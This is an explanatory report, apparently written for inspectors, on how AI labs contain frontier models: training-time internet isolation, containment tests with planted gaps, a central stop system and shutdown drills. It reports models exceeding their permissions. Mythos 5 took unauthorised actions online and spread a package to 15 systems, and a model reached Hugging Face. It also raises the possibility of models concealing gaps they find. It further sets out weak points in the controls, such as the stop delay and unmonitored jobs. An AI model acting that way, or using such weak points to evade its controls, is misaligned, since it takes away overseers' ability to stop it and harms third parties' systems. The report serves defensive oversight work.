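In October OpenAI said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to 日本時事新聞, the training job is meant to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. An inspector can test the isolation by running a harmless program in the training environment that tries to contact a server the company owns. If any message arrives, the isolation has failed. The inspector should repeat the test after every change to the set-up, because the fault in Irregular's exercises was a wrong setting rather than a clever escape.

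This safeguard covers only training, so it doesn't apply when staff later use the model with internet access, after a company review. It also doesn't help with tests that need the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Testers have reason to do this because a model may behave differently when it can look things up. But such a test is a real use of the model, so someone should watch it live and be able to stop it.

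**Containment tests.** OpenAI continuously uses its own models to attack its isolation and look for gaps. The results are hard to interpret, since a month without findings could mean that the isolation is strong or that the models are poor at finding gaps. Planting gaps on purpose would help distinguish the two. If an independent team hides 20 and the models report 17, the company can study the three they missed. It would also notice if a model found gaps and didn't report them. Planted gaps can only imitate the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of, though, and the flaw that led to Hugging Face was new.

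OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), whenever a job asks the model for more output, the software checks that the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has cancelled it. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests, which is safer than a system in which a lost signal would leave the model running.

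An inspector can check this with unannounced drills, which should include switching off the control system to confirm that the jobs stop. The inspector should time each drill from the first forbidden action, because the 35 seconds cover only the time after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. On 20 September, 15 minutes passed before an employee acknowledged the alert. If the employee had hesitated for another 20 minutes, stopping the job in 35 seconds would have made little difference to the total time.

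Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. Halting Mythos 5 would not have removed its package from the 15 systems that had run it, and a program that a model starts on someone else's computer may keep running. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but was still being extended to other research in November, and it can't reach tests that run on a partner's own equipment. Several American politicians want to make shutdown mechanisms compulsory. One bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to shut down, and California's governor has told state officials to advance such a mechanism and check regularly that it works. Experts quoted by Bloomberg doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control them all.

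OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, so there will be pressure to exempt jobs that seem harmless. An inspector should ask for a list of the jobs without monitoring and the reason for each. Replaying old incidents, as Anthropic did, is a useful check on the monitors, but only for behaviour that has already occurred. Anthropic admitted that its tests had not anticipated these incidents.

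Companies also need to check their partners. Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without the usual filters. It has also given METR at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with permission for staff to share confidential information. A developer that uses an outside firm could also run the harmless program described above on the firm's machines before each series of tests.

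None of this helps a company that a model has already broken into, especially if the company hasn't noticed. Developers and their partners could publish the internet addresses that their test machines use. A company that found an unfamiliar connection in its records could then look up the address and find out whom to call.
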